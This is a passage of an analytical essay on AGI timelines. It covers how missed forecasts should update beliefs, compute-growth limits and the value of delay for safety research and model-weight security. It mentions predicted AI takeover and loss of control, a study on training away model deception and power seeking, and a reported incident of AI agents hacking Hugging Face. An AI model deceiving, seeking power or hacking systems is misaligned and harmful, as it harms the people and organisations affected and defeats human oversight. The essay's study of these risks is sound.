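Far more cautious forecasts have also been wrong. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. This is the best evidence here because the institute recorded the forecasts in advance and many people took part. A critic who treats *AI 2027* as proof that people exaggerate AI progress needs to explain why the superforecasters, many of them sceptical of the danger, made the opposite error.

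A forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra shows how such an error can happen. Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the model came close on how much companies would spend and what computing power would cost. But it underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods get more out of the same hardware. It assumed about 30 percent a year, and the true figure was about 200 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of one fairly easy task, where researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. She had said that algorithmic progress was the input she was least sure of.

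Some forecasters underestimated AI progress as recently as 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 percent chance to acceleration on the scale that METR reported. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told readers of his newsletter that he now thought AI capable of fully improving itself was more likely to come in 2027 than in 2028. One of his reasons was a test in which the best model designed experiments and interpreted their results better than human experts did, although the test did not cover choosing which problem to work on.

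Shorter-term forecasts have also missed in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a set of forecasts that had overshot, but its author did not think the forecasters should change their minds much. He also noted that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI to be far off, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

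Other bold forecasts are still open. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* judged three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this forecast to have clearly failed by the middle of that year. If so, AI will be late by Anthropic's forecast but could still arrive decades earlier than Lifland forecast in 2021.

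### When only the date is wrong

*AI 2027* bases its dates mostly on trends in computing power and AI's programming ability, but its warning rests on a separate claim that people will build AI far more capable than themselves before they know how to control its goals. Even if AGI misses every date in the bold forecasts, slower progress in programming ability would not make alignment easier.

These guesses in *AI 2027* were made separately. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his colleagues had chosen what seemed most likely for the timeline, misalignment and government involvement, and had then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals the AI has in the story.

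Still, a wrong date is some evidence of bad judgement, and how much depends on how confident the forecaster was. For example, a reader might think there is an even chance that a group of forecasters understands AI well. The reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if they do and 2 percent if they don't, which averages out at 11 percent. The forecasters' most likely year then passes without AGI. If good forecasters would give such a year only a 20 percent chance, they would miss 80 percent of the time, and bad ones might miss 95 percent of the time. Since a miss is likely either way, the reader's estimate falls only to about 10 percent.

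If the forecasters had instead been 90 percent sure of the year, good forecasters would miss only 10 percent of the time, and the same miss would lower the reader's estimate to about 4 percent. So it matters a lot whether 2027 was a confident prediction or just the most likely year, and the newspapers got this wrong.

The White House policy adviser Sriram Krishnan went further than Marcus. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, he called the idea of imminent AGI "harmful and now effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product could hardly prove that. *AI 2027* had not predicted AGI for 2025, and Marcus, who shared the disappointment, put AGI some 8 to 15 years away, which is sooner than Lifland expected as late as 2022.

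That December, *MIT Technology Review* published interviews with prominent AI safety advocates, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. The interviewer, who writes Obsolete, spoke to 20 people in all and found them still committed. They tended to regard talk of an AI investment bubble as a minor setback. Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Toner thought AGI arriving at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough for many people to work on safety.

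Continued belief in a warning among people who have built careers on it is weak evidence that the warning is true. But Russell's remark can be checked against what he said before anyone could accuse him of changing his position. He was already worried in 2016, when he expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Kokotajlo's case is different because his project has told people to prepare for AI that might come soon. Later dates would weaken the argument for acting this year, even if they did not reduce the danger.

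Soon after GPT-5 came out, Mowshowitz imagined someone warning in 1906 that the risk of war between the great powers was growing, and being told in 1911 that the fear was finally fading because no war had come. He thought the people dismissing AGI were making the same mistake.

The comparison does show that a few quiet years prove little. If the chance of war had been 10 percent a year from 1906, the chance of five years without one would have been about 59 percent. But Mowshowitz picked a warning that came true, which an observer in 1911 couldn't have known. Someone else could pick one of the failed predictions on Palladium's list, such as the famines that overpopulation was supposed to bring. To judge how often people are right to keep worrying after a quiet spell, one would need a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. Without such a list, it made sense in 1911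 to check whether the alliances and arms race behind the warning were still there.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks asked a question of this kind in August 2025, which makes his argument better than most of the others. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces his full statement with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen. Sacks said little about dates, but he understood the warnings to assume a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence.

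Sacks saw the opposite happening. The leading models had similar scores, the companies kept overtaking one another, and their models were developing different strengths. Five large American companies were competing, and open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of humans and AI, with no single AGI in control. Sacks also said AI still could not set its own objectives and needed people to prompt it and check its work.

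If a warning depends on one machine getting far ahead of all its rivals, evidence that no machine can do so is evidence against the danger itself. Sacks was closer to the truth than the scenario on one point that could be tested, the size of the leading company's lead. *AI 2027* put its fictional leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors in late 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the real lead among the top American companies was about zero to two months.

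Sacks looked too early to see a takeoff. People who predict one expect AI to pull ahead once it can do most of the work of AI research, and nobody claimed it could do that in August 2025. He acknowledged that the situation could change, calling the race "highly dynamic."

In 2026, AI moved partway towards the self-improving machine that Sacks said had failed to appear. If METR is right, AI is now responsible for most of the extra speed in Anthropic's AI development, so it has begun to contribute a good deal to its own improvement. But humans still run the process. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

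There is also little public sign of one company pulling far ahead of the others. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Google says that it is speeding up too. The personal blog *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI means recursive self-improvement. The grader of *Situational Awareness* marked only one of its predictions clearly wrong, that open-source models would fade, and that result also supports Sacks's view. Using one index, Lifland and colleagues found that the best Chinese models were only about four months behind in August, though they suspected that the true gap was wider.

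But Sacks was comparing publicly available models. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and staff with access to the most capable one reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Those reports came from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at estimating their own productivity gains. Even so, if the strongest models stay inside the companies, outsiders could see products of similar capability on sale while one company was privately far ahead.

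Sacks's objection has held up on the closeness of the race but less well on self-improvement. A close race is only partly reassuring. It makes it harder for one AI to overpower everyone else, but if several companies reach superintelligence within a few months of each other and none has solved alignment, the world will have several dangerous AIs.

### Do the people who warn always overclaim?

A pattern of exaggeration would be more damaging than one wrong date, because it would give people reason to distrust the forecasters' later claims. Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and said such writing was practically marketing for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is close.

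Some forecasts have been overclaims. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and it wasn't. His company's forecast for early 2027 may be another. These are good reasons to discount what AI companies say about their own progress, particularly when they are raising money.

The independent forecasters have a different record. People who habitually overclaim should err mostly in one direction, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have erred in both. In 2021 Lifland applied a discount like the one Marcus recommends. He assumed that people who work on AI safety lean towards short timelines, and he settled on 2060. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's 2021 piece *What 2026 Looks Like*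 as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Alexander, who wrote that description, is Kokotajlo's co-author and so isn't neutral, but the 2021 piece is public and anyone can compare it with events.

These forecasts are unstable. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years, largely because of one report, much of which Anthropic had redacted. Mowshowitz broadly welcomed the new dates, but he asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months, and he worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a bit less than even. Forecasts that move this much need wide margins of error in both directions. Somebody who dismissed the warnings in January 2026 because the dates had moved later should, by the same reasoning, have taken them more seriously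 in November.

Some forecasters have now put dates on the danger as well as on the technology. In November Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself considered loss of control in 2027 realistic but unlikely. None of them said it would definitely happen. But if people are still plainly in charge at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, that will count against Lifland's and Christiano's judgement of the danger much more than the late arrival of an automated programmer would.

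## Does a missed date make it likelier that dangerous AI never comes?

A missed date is usually some evidence that dangerous AI will never come. The strength of this evidence depends on how long people expected to wait and what else they saw in the meantime.

### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how hope should change during a search that keeps failing. In one of their examples, someone is looking for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If it is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67 percent. But fewer drawers remain, so the chance that it is in the next one has risen from 10 percent to 17 percent.

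Waiting works the same way. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might call between 10 and 11 one morning. The geneticist was putting bottles of flies to sleep and examining them, and an interruption would let the flies wake up and escape. By 10:30 he was right to be less confident that the dean would call at all, but more nervous about starting another bottle.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that dangerous AI comes, and that it is equally likely to come in each of the next 40 years. Each year then has a 2.25 percent chance, and "never" has 10 percent. If 20 years pass without it, 45 percentage points remain for the later years and 10 for "never", so the chance that it ever comes falls to 45 out of 55, or 82 percent. The chance that it comes in the next year rises to 2.25 out of 55, or 4.1 percent.

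| Empty years so far | Chance that it ever comes | Chance that it comes next year | Eventual risk, if risk given arrival is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.25% | 9% |
| 20 | 82% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| 30 | 69% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

In general, if the starting chance is *h*, the number of years is *k*, and *i* of them have passed without success:

chance that it ever comes = *h* × (*k* − *i*) / (*k* − *h* × *i*)

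chance that it comes next year = *h* / (*k* − *h* × *i*)

If twenty years pass without dangerous AI, the risk that it ever comes falls by less than one percentage point, while the risk that it comes in the next year nearly doubles. The chance that it never comes doesn't exceed 50% until year 36.

The effect of a missed date depends heavily on how likely someone thought AI was to begin with. Someone who began at 50 percent would be down to 33 percent after 20 years without it, while someone who began at 100 percent would still be certain it was coming. Falk and colleagues compare the person who is certain to Sherlock Holmes, who knew that one of six busts of Napoleon hid a pearl, so each empty bust made him more hopeful about the next.

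### A search with no last drawer

The example assumes that AI will come within 40 years or not at all, but nobody knows of any such deadline. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, uses a model that has no deadline and in which each year without success makes success in the next year less likely.

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually held to have begun. Once a year this person hears how much effort is going into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, which Davidson defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failures:

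chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success on the first trial, and the smaller *v* is, the faster failures lower the estimate. Davidson's central choices were *N* = 300 and *v* = 1. With these values, the estimated chance of success in the next year was 1 in 300 in 1956 and 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure.

The two models differ because only the desk model has a deadline. Each empty drawer leaves fewer places for the letter to be, so if it is in the desk, it must be in one of the remaining drawers. In Davidson's model, the number of years ahead never shrinks, so a failure is only evidence that the task is hard.

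The models disagree about how likely AI is to arrive next year, but neither gives much reason to conclude from a few missed decades that it will never come. In Davidson's model, any possible technology eventually arrives if people keep trying. He allowed for a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. With *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, the 64 years without AGI would raise that to only about 12 percent. The wait could still be very long, since at one trial a year it would take another 363 years to reach an even chance of success.

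Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson estimated a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted only years, 8 percent when he counted the work of individual researchers, and 15 percent when he counted increases in computing power. The last two estimates were higher because research and computing power were both growing quickly, so each year included more chances to develop AGI.

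His overall estimates, published in March 2021, were 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1 to 18 percent and 5 to 35 percent. They are now mainly of historical interest. Most forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates, and he always meant his estimates as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence.

Davidson also concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it by 2036, and this conclusion has held up better. To put the probability much below 5 percent, a person had to have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be reasonable, but it has to be based on something other than the missed dates.

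A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, called the model useless because there was never a clear-cut "first trial" that could have had a probability. Davidson's answer was that the same results follow from a probability distribution over the total effort AGI requires, without literal trials. But somebody still has to choose *N*, which affects the results more than anything else. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, and he thought all his arguments for particular values were fairly weak.

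### When the growth slows

If reaching AGI depends on effort, the chance of reaching it in a given year should be highest while effort is growing fastest. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that AGI would probably either come by around 2030 or take much longer. AI companies were rapidly multiplying their computing power and staff, and could not keep this up for long without running short of money, electricity, chips and researchers. Todd expected these limits to take effect between about 2028 and 2032. After that, the chance of AGI in any given year would fall, unless AI had become good enough to take over much of the research.

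AI could arrive much later if it missed this window. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times more computing power than companies have now. If their computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, they will have enough in about seven and a half years. If it grows by a factor of 1.5, they will need about 17 years, and at 1.2, about 38.

Toby Ord's forecast implies a yearly chance of transformative AI that rises and then falls. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gave it about a one-in-five chance of coming within five years and a 10 percent chance of taking more than a century, with a median of 2038. If it has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is roughly 4 percent for the first five years, 6 or 7 percent from then until 2038, and less than 2 percent on average for the rest of the hundred years.

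A person who shared Ord's forecast and reached 2038 without transformative AI should expect it less in the following year than they had just before. They should still expect it eventually, since the chance of its arriving within the century would have dropped only from 90 percent to 80. The missed date would mostly mean a long delay, and would lower the eventual risk only modestly.

The limits have not yet stopped computing power from growing extremely fast. According to *AI scaling*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing has grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

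Companies can outgrow the supply of chips only by taking a bigger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they started with a quarter and grew 3 to 4 times a year while the total grew 2.5 times, they would be using all of it between 2028 and 2033. This estimate is rough because it treats spending as a measure of computing power, but it gives nearly the same dates as Todd's. The companies' growth would then have to slow to the pace of the chip industry, which would still be fast by most standards.

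Other limits may come sooner. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* found that companies have trained their leading models for about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and companies are on course to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. They could compensate by using more chips. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* pointed out that bigger projects take longer to build, and that investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see returns before paying for the next step.

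Training text may also run short. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, calculates that a very large model trained in 2026 could use about 400 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models learn from. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times.

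Slower growth in computing power would probably also slow the development of better methods, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this effect in a model of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. If computing power grows at half the rate, so does the horizon, so one that had doubled every six months would double every twelve.

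That model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without needing more hardware, which Todd described as a way to avoid a slowdown. METR's estimate that AI now accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this possibility harder to ignore. The expected slowdown has also not appeared yet. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding one important kind of training at the same rate for only another year or two. That time is nearly up, and by METR's account Anthropic's progress has sped up. This is consistent with Ord's forecast in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, where he said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026.

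### Half a letter

A missed date is evidence about whether AGI will ever come, but so is what people have seen AI learn to do in the meantime. This makes waiting for AGI different from searching a desk for a letter, where an empty drawer shows only that the letter isn't there.

In the 40-year example, after 20 years without dangerous AI, the odds that it is coming are 45 to 10, or a chance of 82 percent. Suppose that during those years AI has learned to write software and prove theorems, and that this much progress was four times as likely if dangerous AI is coming as if it never will. The odds then rise to 180 to 10, which puts the chance of arrival at 95 percent, higher than at the start.

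Davidson deliberately left this kind of evidence out of his model, though he acknowledged that some people think it is the most important kind. It can also lower the estimate. In 2021 he thought his figures for the next few years were too high because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives an example of how much a single year can matter. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, "slop". Two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". A count of missed dates would leave out this change, because 2025 would count only as another year without AGI.

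It is hard to know how much progress remains. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord observes that AI keeps going from poor scores on a test to nearly perfect ones, and then people discover something else it can't do. There might be one more layer of ability left, or ten. Even if METR's trend continued perfectly, nobody would know what task length amounts to AGI.

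Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the gap between how well AI does on tidy tasks and on messy ones is among the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. He describes some odd attempts to measure it, including a simulated vending-machine business and a real café where an AI manager handles staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Results from such projects should probably change people's minds more than another high score in mathematics.

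### The case for never

The strongest recent arguments for a ceiling are about current methods. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that AI needs far more examples than a person to learn the same skill, perhaps thousands of times as many. Companies have compensated with enormous amounts of data and computing power, but the essay argues that they can't keep doing so because repeating the recent expansion in training would be physically impossible.

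Ord adds a reason to expect uneven progress. AI has improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and the system can practise millions of times. Most work can't be checked this way, and Ord says an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one by the same method.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that systems trained mainly on text, such as language models, don't properly understand cause and effect, time or the behaviour of ordinary objects, and that making them bigger won't fix this.

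Together these claims make a good argument because they are consistent with what AI can already do. If they are right, AI would keep beating tests that a computer can mark, then level off well short of general intelligence as the extra data and computing power ran out. Rapid progress on such tests would then be about as likely with a ceiling as without one, so someone convinced by the argument has no reason to make the fourfold update above.

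But the argument applies to only one way of building AI. Human brains learn from modest amounts of experience, so efficient learning is physically possible, and many researchers are trying to reproduce it. LeCun, one of these researchers, rejects language models because he wants to build something that works better. Ord thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, developers may need new conceptual breakthroughs. Such breakthroughs are hard to predict and could come in 2036 or in 2090.

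A ceiling on AI's abilities might also be too high to keep people safe. AI can be dangerous without being able to do everything, and some of the skills that are easiest for it to practise are worrying. Hacking is one example, because a program can check whether an AI has broken into a computer much more easily than whether it has run a café well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was far from an existential catastrophe, but it shows that AI can do real damage while still struggling with ordinary jobs.

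Someone persuaded by the case for a ceiling should lower their estimate of the eventual risk, perhaps by a lot. If they raise the chance of "never" from 10 percent to 50 percent and keep the risk given arrival at 10 percent, the eventual risk falls from 9 percent to 5 percent. To get it below 1 percent, they would have to be more than 90 percent sure that dangerous AI will never come. Missed dates alone can't justify that much confidence. In the 40-year example, the chance of "never" is only 82 percent after 39 years without dangerous AI.

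## What can safety research do with extra years?

The usual reason for thinking AI would be safer if it arrived later is that safety researchers will have done more work by then. Some of that work goes faster with more people, so money can partly replace time. A delay is most valuable for work that takes years however many people join in.

### More people, more years

Suppose safety researchers did 100 person-years of work this year, and that amount has long grown by 25 percent a year. They did 80 person-years last year, 64 the year before, and so on, for a total of 500 so far. Next year they will do 125, which adds 25 percent to the total. The same holds at any steady rate, so if yearly effort grows by 21 percent, each further year adds 21 percent to the total.

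A rough count in 2025 found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The technical group was estimated to be growing by about 21 percent a year. If that rate had always held, technical researchers would have done about 3,500 person-years of work by then. The count relied partly on guesswork from staff pages and publications. It also assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which overstates the early numbers and so understates the growth.

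Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so each person-year of safety research reduces risk by less than the one before. Doing several times as much research therefore won't cut the risk by the same factor. For example, if the risk of catastrophe given AI's arrival starts at 10 percent and each doubling of total research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, quadrupling the research lowers the risk to 8.1 percent.

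| Growth of the field during a ten-year delay | Total research afterwards | Risk given arrival afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 9.3 times as much | 7.1% |
| 21% a year | 6.7 times as much | 7.5% |
| None, after growing 21% a year until then | 2.7 times as much | 8.6% |

The return on each doubling is made up, but the table shows why growth matters. While the field grows steadily, the total doubles every three or four years, and the risk keeps falling at the same proportional rate despite diminishing returns. Once growth stops, each doubling takes longer than the last. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also predicts that a growing workforce will offset diminishing returns, and includes a guess that the risk falls in a roughly straight line, by about a percentage point a year.

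The safety research workforce of 1,100 people is tiny compared with the Apollo programme's, which was about 400,000. A government that wanted ten times as much safety research could try to pay for it now instead of hoping for a delay. Extra years are worth more for research that hiring more people would not speed up.

### Work that cannot be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks alignment includes a lot of work that must be done in sequence. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can share 900 of them, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings it two years closer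 is "a death sentence", even if it also gets all of the 900 person-years done.

Soares was warning against research that speeds up AI, but his model also applies to delays. If AGI were due in 20 years, a four-year delay would achieve nothing because the long projects would still be unfinished when AGI arrived, while a five-year delay would save everyone. In this model, the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives stays high and then drops suddenly, rather than falling a little with each year of delay, and nobody can tell from the outside how close the drop is.

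Soares thinks that many people can study the behaviour of existing AI systems at once, but that theoretical understanding of minds has to develop one step at a time. New concepts may take someone years of solitary thought, and progress sometimes has to wait for a generation that has grown up with the old ideas and can think beyond them.

One reader objected that his examples of slow work all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can do a great deal in parallel, as they have in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve, even in principle. Another reader thought people might manage without a full theory if they had practical methods that worked on today's AI, and that AI then helped them extend those methods to the next generation before anyone built it.

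The disagreement is largely about whether alignment needs a theory. Soares offers no evidence for his figure of 25 years, which he chose for a simplified example. Ord also counts this sort of sequence as a reason to start early, but said it was the factor he was least certain about. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. If Ord is right, a short delay could be enough to finish the slow work, but on Soares's figures it would probably make no difference.

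Training researchers is slow too. Most newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed the year before. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 in 100 applicants, so recruits are plentiful, but there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. Rapid growth makes this worse, because in a field that grows by 21 percent a year, at most 39 percent of the researchers can have been there for five years, even if nobody leaves. More money can attract beginners but can't replace the years they need to gain experience.

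### Securing the weights

A well-aligned model is less reassuring if someone can steal it. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, consulted security experts and AI company staff about how to prevent this, and defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and the fifth should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

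RAND's benchmark for security level 3 includes two independent layers of security. Its benchmark for level 5 includes eight, and the model weights are stored on a network with no outside connection. RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the necessary work might take years.

Estimates of how long it would take to reach security level 5 are rough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, says that it could take five years of research and development, and that most AI companies are only at level 2 or 3. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American security depended on protecting AI systems tomorrow, the country would "still be years away from being able to do so". He proposed a national effort over two to three years, though secure data centres alone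 would cost tens of billions of dollars.

More time may not be enough to stop the most capable states. Some experts RAND consulted thought no system could ever seriously hinder them, while others, at the opposite extreme, thought security level 3 would keep everyone out. Both groups would expect little benefit from the years spent getting from level 3 to level 5.

Work on the highest security level has begun. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, focuses on what companies must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Research ideas may be harder to protect than model weights because a person can pass one on in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that keeping such ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting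 and limits on employees' travel, and that some of these measures might also need years of preparation.

People know roughly how to build a secure data centre, but not how to develop a theory of minds. A delay would clearly be useful for building secure data centres, provided that someone starts the work.

### Work that comes too early

The main objection to counting on extra years is that research done long before AGI may not fit the AI that arrives. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* argued that because people see the distant future less clearly than the near future, someone could spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as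 much as research done later.

Ord thought recruiting, training and fundraising were more valuable early on because their effects multiply. For example, an hour spent persuading people to join the cause could produce a hundred hours of work later. The experts he cited gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so he recommended gathering people and money first and leaving most of the technical work for later decades.

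He was right that it was hard to see ahead. In 2014 nobody was trying to reach AGI with large language models. Many of the problems that safety researchers now study, such as chatbots agreeing with whatever the user believes, barely made sense before capable chatbots existed. The tests are new too. HarmBench, which checks whether a model will comply with harmful requests, dates from 2024, and MASK, which checks whether a model lies under pressure, dates from 2025. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that later models should understand instructions better, which would make some safety work easier. It also notes that some research does not depend on the type of AI, presumably including Soares's theoretical projects.

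Fifteen extra years could help safety research much more if they come when AI is close to the dangerous level, because researchers can then test their ideas on systems similar to the dangerous ones. If the years come before anyone knows how to build AGI, researchers may spend much of that time on the wrong systems.

One reader of *A note about differential technological development* guessed that each doubling of the length of this late period could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the whole future. The period would run from when people understand roughly what AGI will look like to when it becomes strongly superintelligent. Someone else replied that the period might not exist, because people could build a superintelligence before they understood what it was made of. This is plausible, since companies already sell models whose inner workings they only partly understand.

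There is still a good argument, which Ord credits to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, for doing some technical work early. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each person's contribution will matter more. Suppose AI arrives in either 5 or 20 years, and research grows by 21 percent a year. There will be about 17 times as much research by the later date. If every doubling of research lowers the risk by the same amount, an extra person-year is worth about 17 times as much if AI arrives in 5 years.

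Suppose the early case has a one-in-five chance, and that if AI takes 20 years, research done today would be worth only a tenth as much as later research. If a person-year of well-timed research in the late case counts as 1, the expected value of a person-year today is 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 3.5. A person-year saved for later has an expected value of 0.8, because it comes too late in the early case. Research today is therefore worth more than four times as much, even though most of it will probably turn out to be badly aimed.

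Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* also argues that uncertainty about the date should shape the whole portfolio of work. But preparing for early arrival takes people away from preparing for late arrival. If a company expects AGI in 2028, it has little reason to start on a secure data centre that won't be ready until 2031. If the expected date then slips by a year every year until AGI arrives in 2035, the company may never start, although it had plenty of time. Extra years are therefore more useful when people know about them in advance.

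### When AI does the research

The late period would matter even more if AI took over most of the safety research. Suppose people have done 3,500 person-years of technical safety work when a company develops AI that can do the work of 10,000 researchers. An extra year just after that point would add 10,000 person-years, nearly three times all the earlier work, compared with perhaps 700 for an extra year just before it.

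In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI can already do. They chose ten measurable failures, including deception, power seeking, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to correct it in a small open model. Each agent read existing research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then tried again, using what the other agents had found.

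The agents could not see the test questions or train the small model to imitate a stronger one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and for each one their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not known about. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when another AI system questioned the models in open-ended conversations.

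For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair to the people. The people had one attempt and could not see how their ideas performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A better test of whether the agents needed people gave them the human ideas as starting points. Thirty such runs did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

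Two of the three authors work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but they published their code and tests. The more important limitation is that the agents always had a score to improve, because people had already identified each failure and worked out how to measure it.

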